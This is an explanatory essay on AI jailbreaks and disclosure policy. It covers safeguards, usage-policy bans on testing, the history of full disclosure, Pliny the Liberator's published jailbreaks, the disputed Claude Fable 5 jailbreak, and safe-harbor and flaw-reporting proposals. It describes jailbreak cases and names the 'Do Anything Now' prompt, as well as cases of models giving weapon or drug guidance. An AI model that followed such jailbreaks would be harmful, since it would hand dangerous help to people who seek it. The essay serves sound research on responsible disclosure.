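# Where public criticism of AI behavior ends and the spreading of jailbreaks begins

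## Why testing, criticism and jailbreaking are hard to separate

Safeguards are the training, filters, access limits and monitoring that developers use to try to stop an AI model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model to give that help anyway. Criminals use jailbreaks, and so do researchers, journalists and hobbyists who want to show that a safeguard does not work. The evidence these testers publish can serve as instructions for other people. Researchers, developers and governments disagree about what testers may do and how much of it they may publish.

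Most large developers combine several safeguards, a strategy that the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. They train the model to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. They also monitor use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company, which makes the Claude models, to warn, throttle, suspend or cut off users it suspects of a violation.

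In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which work for one or a few requests, from universal ones, which work across many, even in unrelated fields. Universal jailbreaks have become harder to find on the best-defended models, but people still find them. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of red teaming (testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an adversary would) had produced no universal jailbreak against its defenses. In April the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The safety non-profit FAR.AI then tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that the cost of reliably jailbreaking them varied more than a hundredfold.

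A successful jailbreak exposes a flaw, which people in this debate define as any behavior of an AI system that causes or risks harm, whether or not it is a security hole. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, count biased outputs and privacy leaks as flaws alongside jailbreaks. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point out that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones, so a finding about one company's model may concern several companies.

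### Why a critic may have to break the rules

Suppose a critic suspects that a model would help someone build a weapon. The critic asks directly and the model refuses, which shows only that it refuses direct requests. To find out how it would respond to a more determined person, the critic has to try to get around the refusal as that person would.

Developers' usage policies forbid testing guardrails without permission. Anthropic bans bypassing its guardrails, for example by jailbreaking, without prior authorization. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version in force since 20 November, forbid both "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". Neither ban has an exception for good motives, although OpenAI may exempt particular partners case by case. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek,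 Google, OpenAI and xAI. All five had clauses against abuse of the platform, which often covered breaching guardrails. The researchers conclude that the terms prohibit independent work on how guardrails fail, which they consider important.

The ban is broad because a company that sees a request for something dangerous knows little about the person who typed it. Vassilev, in a 2025 presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described misuse as deliberately circumventing the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. Testers and criminals both do this. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, accept that developers wrote these terms to deter malicious users, but object that the same terms give a company the right to close a researcher's account, or sue, over work meant to make the model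 safer.

### Probing and publishing

People in this dispute often fail to distinguish probing, which is getting the model to misbehave, from publishing, which is telling other people about it. A person can probe for months and tell nobody, or repost a stranger's jailbreak without ever having used the model. Probing alone gives a dangerous answer to one person, who may or may not do harm with it. The risk from publishing depends on how much of the finding is shared and how many people read it.

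Existing rules already separate testing from publishing, sometimes in odd ways. OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties, programs that pay outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules, for jailbreaks that draw out help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both companies make participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, under which the agreement covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". (Rich Barton-Cooper finds and reports jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI.) Participants in such a bounty may test the model but may not publish what they find. A columnist who tries a jailbreak at home and writes about it has already broken the usage policy by trying it.

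### Six degrees of publication

An invented case illustrates how much a publication gives away. A bookshop runs a chatbot that discusses detective novels and has a safeguard against naming the murderer. A tester finds a way of asking that makes it name the murderer in every novel she tries. Someone who enjoys spoiling endings for strangers wants to misuse her finding.

| What the tester publishes | What a reader gets who wants to check the claim | What a reader gets who wants to misuse it |
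|---|---|---|
| A complaint in words: "the chatbot gives away endings" | Her word for it, and a reason to try the chatbot | The knowledge that a way exists |
| A redacted transcript, with her request and the murderer's name blacked out | Some evidence, though a transcript is easy to fake and this one is impossible to repeat | Hardly more than the complaint gave |
| The full output, without her request | A chance to compare the answer with the last chapter and see that it is right | One spoiled ending |
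| A general description of the weakness, without the wording | With some skill, a way to build a similar test; a failed attempt proves little | With the same skill, a head start |
| The exact prompt | A test that anyone can repeat in a minute, count, and try on other chatbots | Every ending, until the shop repairs the chatbot |
| A ready-made tool: a web page that takes a title and returns the murderer | Quick testing on hundreds of novels, but little new evidence | Every ending with no effort, and perhaps a new prompt after each repair |

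The exact prompt is the most useful detail for someone checking a reported flaw. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a single transcript doesn't show whether the flaw appears once in a thousand tries or every time. Longpre and Appel want reports of such flaws to include how often the bad output appears, and an outsider can hardly verify that figure without the prompt. Unfortunately, the prompt also enables people with no skill to misuse the model.

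The order of danger in these rows does not always hold. With detective novels, publishing the full output gives away one ending. Publishing a working recipe for a nerve agent would do more damage than publishing a general description of the weakness, and probably more than publishing a prompt that the developer had already blocked.

Some researchers disclose only part of what they find. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes the general categories of approach that worked but withholds the exact prompts, which others can request for replication. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, keeps the attack strings of its jailbreak benchmark private, citing cybersecurity norms. But these choices follow no common rule. Longpre and colleagues, drawing on informal talks among people who test AI models, found wide disagreement on whether to release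 findings, methods or prompts at all. Some testers are unsure what they may say and tell only a few personal contacts, so nobody else can reproduce their work.

### Four tests for drawing the line

People who try to separate criticism from the spreading of jailbreaks usually look at the tester's intent, how harmful the content is, how reusable the published material is, and whether the developer was notified beforehand. Each criterion sounds reasonable alone, but they lead to different conclusions even in ordinary cases.

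Take intent first. Longpre and colleagues borrow the US Department of Justice's 2022 definition of good-faith research, which is testing done solely to find or fix a flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm, and they extend it from security to any behavior that a usage policy forbids. Now imagine a tester who posts a working universal jailbreak on X the evening she finds it, because she thinks embarrassment will force a quick repair. Her intent may be excellent, and any reader with worse intent can still copy the prompt. (The second half of the Department's definition, about avoiding harm, might catch her. But that half is about conduct and no longer about intent.)

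Checking whether a post contains harmful content also fails to show whether it spreads a jailbreak. In the early days of ChatGPT, users shared a prompt called "Do Anything Now", which, according to CNAS, worked when added to almost any request. Someone who demonstrated it by getting ChatGPT to swear would have published nothing harmful to read, but would still have given readers a method for getting help with weapons.

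A post can also publish dangerous information without giving readers a jailbreak they can reuse. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and attached partly blacked-out screenshots in which the model gave step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. If he had instead posted the full screenshots without the prompt, nobody could have reused the jailbreak from them, but the guidance would still have been public.

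He got only an automated reply to his email, which raises the question of how much prior notice should count when nobody answers. Prior notice and reusability can also lead to opposite judgments of the same project. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the team behind JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks, shared its jailbreak material with leading AI companies before publication. The team defended going public on the grounds that the code for most attacks was already open and that training on known jailbreaks is a promising way to harden a model. The *ADVERSA* researcher told no company, reasoning that the weaknesses were already well known, but withheld the prompts. JailbreakBench therefore passes on prior notice but fails on reusability, while the reverse is true of *ADVERSA*.

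Intent seems the hardest of the four to apply, since only the tester can observe it. Anyone can judge content and reusability from the publication itself. CNAS has proposed rating a jailbreak's severity by what it unlocks and how widely people can reproduce it, without considering motive.

### Criticism that needs no jailbreak

Much criticism of AI behavior doesn't require bypassing a safeguard. A user can ask about a court case and catch the model inventing it, or submit the same job application under two names and compare the results. A mother can show a reporter the chat in which a model agreed with her son that the neighbors were sending him coded messages. Davidson and colleagues mention that the consultancy Deloitte gave clients reports containing references an AI had made up, which can be discovered with a library catalogue. They also describe how users of xAI's Grok uploaded photographs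 of women and asked the model to undress them, which produced at least 20,000 images in about two weeks from 25 December 2025. Users appear to have raised the alarm before xAI's own checks did.

Developers welcome some criticism. Anthropic asks anyone who meets an inaccurate, biased or harmful output to report it by email or with the thumbs-down button. OpenAI's policy, however, lists unsolicited safety testing separately from circumventing safeguards, so a systematic test for bias could fall under the ban even if it bypassed nothing. The policy does not define safety testing, and its passage on training other models allows research and "model evaluation and benchmarking". Longpre and colleagues report that Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or explanation, after the artist's tests had found a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator.

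### What software security worked out first

The vocabulary for handling such findings comes largely from software security, where people began to organize after a self-copying program, the "Internet worm", hit about 6,000 computers in November 1988. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, recalls in its own history that the reaction was isolated and uncoordinated, with duplicated effort and conflicting solutions. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) describes what happened next. Scherlis, an official at the US defense research agency DARPA who had spent 72 hours helping to stop the worm, wrote a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". On 14 November, twelve days after the attack, DARPA's Craig Fields ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and the two agreed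 to create a center there. It became the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which takes in reports of software vulnerabilities and coordinates repairs among the companies affected.

CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes the options for disclosing a security flaw. Full disclosure means publishing everything at once, usually without telling the vendor first. Under coordinated disclosure, which CERT/CC favors, the finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, agrees on a publication date and typically leaves out the working example of an attack. The agreed wait is called an embargo, and Longpre and colleagues give 90 days as the usual length. Many companies also publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which states which flaws they accept reports on, how to report them and what they promise the reporter. For instance, Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability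 Disclosure Policy* explains when the AI company will treat outside research as authorized.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they have. Zhu and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks end up on social media because even experienced researchers cannot find where to report them.

There are four competing positions on how jailbreaks should be handled. Supporters of open publication want testers to be free to publish jailbreaks, including the exact prompts, so that the public can check developers' claims and press for fixes. Supporters of private reporting want testers to go to the developer first and publish after a delay, in return for the developer's promise not to sue them or close their accounts. A third group would let each developer decide who may test its models and what testers may reveal.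 A fourth group wants government to have a role in receiving reports, judging their severity and ordering a response. In June 2026, for example, a US Commerce Department directive over a reported jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 temporarily.

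## The case for publishing jailbreaks openly

People who post working jailbreaks where anyone can copy them argue that users deserve to know a model's weaknesses, and that those who would exploit the weaknesses probably know them already. People made the same argument about weak locks before computers existed, and software security researchers built a working practice on it in the 1990s.

### From locks to mailing lists

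Two years after picking some of the most trusted locks in England, the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs argued in the *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) that well-meaning people were wrong to fear that open talk about weak locks would teach others to be dishonest. "Rogues are very keen in their profession", he wrote, and they had understood lockpicking long before locksmiths began discussing it among themselves. In *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?* (2003), the cryptographer Matt Blaze noted that computer security specialists widely accept this reasoning, while locksmiths have partly gone back to secrecy. As a result, he wrote, a buyer can hardly find out whether a particular lock has a known weakness.

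The practice of openly publishing software vulnerabilities developed on mailing lists. Scott Chasin started one, Bugtraq, in November 1993 in response to what he saw as the failings of existing institutions, particularly CERT/CC. Its policy was to publish vulnerabilities whether or not the vendor had responded. In 2002, when many readers felt Bugtraq had gotten worse, Len Rose started a rival list called Full Disclosure.

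Vendors hated full disclosure, and by 2001 they had a good example to point to. Worms such as Code Red and Nimda had done billions of dollars of damage in a year. Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's security response center, wrote in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) that security researchers had helped the worms' makers by publishing "blueprints for building these weapons". Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and prominent advocate of full disclosure, answered in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* (2001) that Microsoft was leading a campaign to restrict information about vulnerabilities.

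In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), Schneier argued that software companies have little reason to pay for repairing flaws, because the flaws mostly hurt users, but that they do care about bad publicity. By his account, researchers used to report flaws privately, and vendors ignored them or threatened to sue. Later, researchers announced that a flaw existed but left out the details, and vendors called it "theoretical" until somebody used it in an attack. Vendors started to repair flaws routinely only when researchers published everything.

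Not everyone who accepts this history wants every flaw published the day it is found. Shostack + Friends Blog's *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) objected to an earlier version of Schneier's argument on the grounds that vendors respond to the threat of disclosure. Schneier took much the same view in 2007, arguing that giving the vendor a head start is a good idea, but only while researchers can still publish if the vendor does nothing. In *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure*, the research firm Securosis concedes that full disclosure helps "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who run other people's tools, but supports it because many vendors would otherwise hide flaws to save the cost of patching.

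### Applying the argument to AI models

Schneier's point about incentives seems, if anything, stronger for AI. When a chatbot helps somebody write malware, the victims may never have used the chatbot, so they can't complain to its developer as customers or take their money elsewhere. Private reports don't reliably make up for this lack of pressure. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for many leading developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers still dispute the severity of its findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. A hobbyist with only a support address can expect less from a private report, but a working jailbreak posted on X at least gets noticed.

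Publishing a jailbreak also lets outsiders judge how serious it is. Developers mostly grade reported jailbreaks themselves, often against criteria that outsiders cannot see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to give low grades, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. A finder who has signed a confidentiality agreement can't contest the grade in public. Once the exact prompt is public, people who have seen it work can dispute a developer's claim that the flaw is trivial.

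Public prompts also help other developers, particularly when the same weakness affects several models. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared, some of them professionally at large companies. One professional described starting with a formal academic framework, then going "back to square one" and doing what people on Twitter had been doing for six months. Developers of the affected models came to use a few enthusiasts' collections of prompts as reference works.

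Supporters also say that publishing adds little danger, because anyone who wants a jailbreak can find one. FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. 0DIN (2026), a company that runs a bug bounty for AI models, reported that it already had 11 working jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 when a different one made headlines. Like Hobbs's point about rogues, this argument holds for determined attackers with some skill, but it is weaker for people who would paste a jailbreak and never assemble one themselves.

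### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known practitioner of open publication is a pseudonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator, formerly Pliny the Prompter. On 13 May 2024, about four hours after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, Pliny posted a prompt on X that got past the model's restrictions. According to VentureBeat (2024), which interviewed Pliny, anyone could paste the prompt into ChatGPT and get explicit song lyrics or an attempted diagnosis from an X-ray, until OpenAI blocked it. Other jailbreaks by Pliny had produced instructions for making methamphetamine.

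Pliny gave VentureBeat several motives for jailbreaking models. They "intensely dislike" being told they can't do something, and they enjoy beating a company's large research staff. They also wanted to show the public what models could really do and that filters were mostly futile. They called public jailbreaking "a public service" that did part of the developers' job. Pliny reported some warnings but no bans, and said the companies that had been in touch were impressed.

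Schneier wanted software vendors to fix their products and saw publicity as the way to make them. When asked how quickly companies repaired the flaws, Pliny replied that, to their knowledge, none of the jailbreaks had ever been fully patched, and that a few retries or a couple of changed words would get an old prompt working again. If so, publishing the jailbreaks had forced no lasting repair. Pliny, however, thinks it would most likely be better to remove the restrictions altogether, so a jailbreak that survives every patch is evidence for their position. Someone who wants stronger safeguards can still value that evidence, but need not want the prompt in circulation.

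Pliny sat out a $30,000 bounty from Anthropic, partly because they wanted the resulting data made public. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the notes to a podcast with Pliny and a colleague called John V, reports that Pliny also complained of software bugs, faulty judging and shifting goals. The two belong to BT6, a collective of 28 hackers whose rule is roughly that they are not interested in work if they can't release the data. John V also co-founded a 40,000-member Discord server for jailbreakers. The notes describe guardrails as "security theater" and place real safety work in the physical world and in the systems around a model, which could include controlling who can buy dangerous chemicals. The view is coherent, but acting on it would mean giving up one layer of protection before the others are in place.

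### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with strict safeguards on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. The system switches requests in these areas to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Shortly after the release, Pliny announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5 and obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* (2026), the evidence was a set of screenshots and a text that Pliny presented as the model's internal instructions.

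Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had not jailbroken its safety systems. It said a real jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. In Anthropic's account, Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused in conversation, which is possible with nearly every language model, while the separate classifiers stayed in place. The company added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 (the switch to Opus 4.8 might explain this) and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous content.

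Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Pliny got past a safeguard if a refusal counts as one, but Pliny's screenshots may well fail the test of whether a user obtains dangerous help. Schneier accepted the claim, writing in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

An outsider with only screenshots could hardly tell who was right, and only Anthropic could check its records to see which model had produced which answer. A supporter of full disclosure could fairly say the problem was that too little had been published. They would also find Anthropic's answer familiar from Schneier's history, in which vendors called flaws theoretical until someone proved otherwise, although a vendor would give the same answer if it were right. If Anthropic was right that the outputs held nothing beyond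 public knowledge, Pliny's post did little harm.

### The jailbreak Pliny kept back

On 12 June Anthropic disabled Fable 5 to comply with the US government's directive. 0DIN attributed this to Pliny's post, which it said had drawn enough attention to bring the model to a regulator's notice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a different finding, in which someone essentially asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic was partly guessing, because the government's letter gave no details. But its account is the better informed of the two, because it had reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the directive.

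Six weeks later, on 24 July, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but decided not to publish it for fear of more model bans. The fear had some basis. Earlier that month, the US government had lifted its restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in the model within hours. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, called this "the same pattern that forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline".

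Pliny's decision points to a weakness in the argument from publicity. Schneier assumed that publication embarrasses a company into repairing the flaw. When a government may respond by taking the model away from everybody, a publisher who wants freer access to AI has a reason to stay silent, especially about serious findings. Meanwhile the public is left with a claim it can't check, roughly as it was with software flaws before full disclosure. If Pliny gave the details to no developer, nobody can repair the flaw either.

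### People who do it for fun

Pliny is unusual in being famous for this. Most people who try to get around a chatbot's refusals have more ordinary reasons, and most of them probably never publish anything. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly in the summer of 2024. Of the 351 who said a chatbot had refused them something, 231 (about two in three) had tried to get it anyway. They made up over a quarter of all respondents.

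Their motives were split almost evenly among entertainment, curiosity about the system's limits and wanting a particular piece of information, and many people named more than one. One respondent was writing a book and needed help with a gory scene. Another was sure that there was nothing wrong with the request and that the chatbot had misunderstood it. The survey counted even mild attempts and did not check whether they worked. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether most of this should be called "exploring a new technology" rather than jailbreaking.

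The people Inie and colleagues interviewed were more committed. They included professors, artists, professional penetration testers and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Most did their jailbreaking in their own time, out of curiosity and for fun ("Does it need a purpose?" one asked). Many were also worried about where the technology was going. One wanted the public to understand that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not have his systems under control, and that they would "break down immediately" against a clever opponent. Social credit was another motive, and one participant mentioned a viral tweet, seen by about 100,000 people, in which ChatGPT rewrote a rap song in the style of Chaucer.

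These people routinely shared their work, built on each other's prompts, and took care to credit whoever had thought of an idea first. Only one reported being criticized for publishing, by somebody who complained that the publicity was turning jailbreaking into a craze. None described wanting to do harm, but the researchers had looked for people who shared their work openly, and they treat the absence of malice as part of what defines red teaming. The interviews show that a sincere community existed in the winter of 2022–23, but not what share of all jailbreakers belonged to it. The models of that winter could also do far less damage than those of 2026.

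The scene has since grown well beyond the dozen or so active Twitter users whom one interviewee described. An early academic collection held 78 prompts from a single website. By 2025 much of the activity had moved to chat servers. *PrompTrend* (2025), a study of jailbreaks shared online, first found 42.9 percent of them on Discord. The prompts rarely worked, with success rates of 2.8 percent for those from Discord, 2.1 percent for Reddit and 1.3 percent for the code-sharing site GitHub. A jailbreak copied at random from a forum will therefore usually fail, which supports the claim that publication is less dangerous than it sounds. But people pass around the rare prompt that works on nearly everything, and these averages are little help in judging how dangerous it is to publish that one.

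### Whether a developer can repair a jailbreak

Schneier's argument depends on the vendor being able to fix the problem. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but a jailbreak may rely on a general tendency of the model, so blocking one wording leaves many others. Google gave a similar reason for not running a disclosure program for jailbreaks, saying that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If that is right, publishing a general technique gives people a tool that stays useful for a long time.

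Barton-Cooper and Gleave reject Google's claim. They say that companies can usually implement a fix once they know about a jailbreak, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks on the basis of a few examples. 0DIN's figures also suggest that safeguards improve. It counted 130 working jailbreaks for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, although the suspension cut the last test short and the true number is probably higher. A company that hosts its own model also has an advantage that Microsoft lacked in 2001, since it can change the safeguards once, for everybody, without waiting for millions of people to install an update. (Nobody can do this for a model that people have already downloaded.)

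These replies weaken the objection, but they also weaken the case for immediate publication. If the developer can repair the flaw within weeks, the public loses little by waiting. If the developer can't repair it at all, publishing the prompt won't get it fixed and will give attackers a jailbreak that keeps working. Immediate publication makes most sense when the developer could repair the flaw but won't.

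Security researchers sometimes publish flaws that no update can remove. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a group called Paradigm Shift released an attack on a flaw in the iPhone's hardware. An owner who reads about it can at least buy a newer phone. People whom a chemical weapon might hurt have no comparable step when they learn that a chatbot will help build one. They can press the developer or the government to act, but for that they need good evidence that the flaw exists, not the prompt itself.

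### When the post contains the danger

Jailbreakers often post the dangerous help they got from a model, since this is the usual way to show that the model gives it. A security advisory, by contrast, explains how a thief could get into a database but leaves out the stolen records.

The common reply is that the information was available anyway. Anthropic made the same point in its own defense over Fable 5, saying that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without any bypass. This is a good reply when it is true, but the person posting often can't tell whether it is. A hobbyist who has never studied chemistry can't tell whether a synthesis route comes from a textbook or fills in a step that textbooks leave out, and the post may have been up for days by the time an expert looks at it.

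A tester can instead demonstrate the technique on something harmless, as Pliny did with song lyrics. This removes most of the risk of publishing a narrow jailbreak, but not a universal one like the "Do Anything Now" prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want far more openness from developers, conclude that nobody can safely post a powerful jailbreak before the developer has blocked it.

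## The case for private reporting with protection for testers

If nobody should post a powerful jailbreak before the developer has blocked it, testers need someone to report it to and a reason to report it. Supporters of private reporting want developers to provide that reason by promising not to sue testers or close their accounts.

Many software companies already offer security researchers terms like these. The few AI developers that offered them in early 2024 mostly limited them to traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account, and left out jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that a lack of good reporting channels is dangerous. They cite Anthropic's warning that a malicious researcher who has no legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak may sell it on a black market. Other frustrated people who find jailbreaks will publish them for attention,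 in retaliation or to force a quick fix.

### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024, 23 researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT published a proposal that AI companies offer good-faith testers a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbor, a promise not to close or throttle their accounts. Much of the later work builds on this proposal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies to adopt it. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, published the group's announcement of the letter.

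Under the legal safe harbor, the company authorizes good-faith testing, which removes its main ground for suing the tester under US anti-hacking law. It also gives up any claim that the tester unlawfully bypassed its technical protections, and it waives its own terms where they forbid the testing. If someone else sues the tester, the company will make it known that the tester acted in good faith. A prosecutor could still bring charges, because the company can give up only its own claims.

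Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" on that question. A promise to spare honest testers gives them little protection if the company can read an embarrassing result before deciding whether the tester was honest.

The proposal includes a technical safe harbor because a company can end a research project without suing anyone, by closing an account or limiting how many requests it may send. Longpre and colleagues argue that such measures keep honest testers away from the weaknesses that malicious users are exploiting. Under the safe harbor, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize testers' accounts, would not restrict research for being against its interests, and would reinstate accounts it had penalized by mistake. This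 commitment is weaker than the legal one, which has no "reasonable efforts" qualifier.

The tester accepts duties in return:

- Test only the systems that the company has put in scope.
- Don't invade anyone's privacy, disrupt the service or destroy data.
- If the flaw exposes other people's data, stop, report it at once and delete all copies.
- Report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for the agreed period, or for as long as releasing them would break the law.

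### Who decides what counts as good faith

Somebody still has to tell testers from abusers, and Longpre and colleagues offer two ways to do it. In the first, universities, non-profits or a US government program that shares computing resources with researchers would choose whom to admit before any testing starts. Testers would use access keys that the company could trace to the organization that admitted them, and that organization would answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan acted as a similar intermediary for independent researchers who wanted Meta's user data. Longpre and colleagues concede that a company could defeat the arrangement by picking very few partners or leaving out its critics.

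The other way is to review suspensions after they happen. An appendix to the proposal combines this with advance registration. Suppose a doctoral student wants to test whether a model will help with explosives. She fills in a form with her name, access key, university, research topic, dates and the forbidden subjects she expects to touch. When the company's monitoring later flags her account, staff look up the form and check whether her institution is recognized, whether the flagged requests fit her topic and dates, and whether there is any sign she has broken the disclosure rules. If the company is still worried, it can suspend her, but it must then tell her supervisor why. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and should get a decision within a fixed time such as 30 days.

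The company may suspend a flagged user who filed no form. This fits badly with the rest of the proposal, which would base protection on how people test and not on who they are. Pliny would presumably fail the check on institutions, and so would many of the hobbyists who jailbreak models. They could still rely on the promise not to sue, but someone working alone at home is probably more likely to lose an account than to be sued.

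Companies did little in response. OpenAI, after reading an early draft, extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the wording ambiguous. Cohere, a smaller developer, already allowed adversarial testing if testers reported their results. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the proposal's authors, still concluded that none of the seven developers they had examined offered comprehensive protection.

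### From a promise to a reporting system

A safe harbor protects a tester who reports a flaw, but it doesn't establish where she should send the report or get it to other companies whose systems have the same flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors from 24 organizations, addresses these problems. In their summary of the paper, Longpre and Appel propose a standard report form for naming the system, describing the flaw, explaining how to reproduce it and listing the policies it violates. Testers would no longer have to guess what a developer wants to know.

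Each developer would run a program that accepts reports of safety flaws as well as security holes. People could report anonymously and stay in contact while the company reproduces and repairs the flaw. Many companies offer only an email address, which Longpre and Appel consider inadequate for this. They also want companies to promise not to take legal action without evidence that a tester broke their rules, so testers would not have to prove their innocence.

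The paper's most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. App makers often build products on somebody else's model without telling the public, so a tester who finds a flaw in the model can't know everyone it affects. The center would pass her report to the model's developer, companies that host the model, makers of products built on it and, where relevant, government agencies. It would tell the public after a delay, and for sensitive flaws it would set the length of that delay and handle developers' requests for more time.

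### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

HackerOne, which hosts bug bounties and disclosure programs for other organizations, contributed to the 2025 paper. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a text that its customers can adopt for their programs. This saves customers from writing their own and testers from studying a different text for each company.

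HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines AI research as good-faith if the tester is looking for or correcting "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", works in a way designed to avoid harm, and uses the results mainly to make the system or its users safer. HackerOne's older definition for security research covers only security flaws and requires the tester to act "solely" for that purpose. The AI version omits "solely", which seems to leave room for someone who also wants a bounty or a publication. Its examples of conduct that may fall outside the definition include withholding findings until somebody pays, taking sensitive data and copying the system to build a competing product.

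An adopting company exempts such research from conflicting terms of service. It promises not to sue the tester or report her, even if she bypassed its technical protections, and to speak up for her if a third party sues. These commitments closely follow the legal half of the 2024 proposal but leave out most of the technical half. A company that has waived its terms would have less reason to suspend a tester, but the statement contains no promise about accounts and no way to appeal a suspension.

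It is less clear who has adopted the AI safe harbor. According to HackerOne, new programs get the older security safe harbor by default, while the AI version applies only if the company switches it on. The January announcement listed Anthropic, General Motors and the US Department of Defense among HackerOne's customers but named no adopters of the AI version. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's former disclosure program, the older safe harbor is marked as adopted and the entry for the AI version is empty. Anthropic has since moved its reporting to a different program, so the empty entry does not show what it offers now. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered its request for comment on the framework.

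### FLARE-AI

In mid-2026 several of the same researchers released a working version of the standard report. To prepare it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The security researchers among these experts tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found.

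The 12 systems had little in common. OpenAI's form for security flaws had 7 fields, while the one run by MITRE, a US research non-profit, had 53. Only three of the systems let reporters stay anonymous, and nine had some way to make a report public. Organizations that receive reports said they badly need to know whether the reporter has gone public or is about to, so they can decide how fast to act, but only CERT/CC and Google asked for this information.

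Testers wanted short reporting forms, but the organizations receiving the reports wanted detail. A developer that hears of a flaw "in Claude", for instance, also needs to know the version, the mode and whether the tester used Anthropic's website or another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in a dozen organizations' forms could take a tester a day or more.

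FLARE-AI opens with three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could somebody use it with bad intent, and does it involve sexual images of children? Answering yes to the third ends the normal process and sends the reporter to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the form adapts to the answers. Testers must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. They then download a report that recipients' software can read and choose who should get it.

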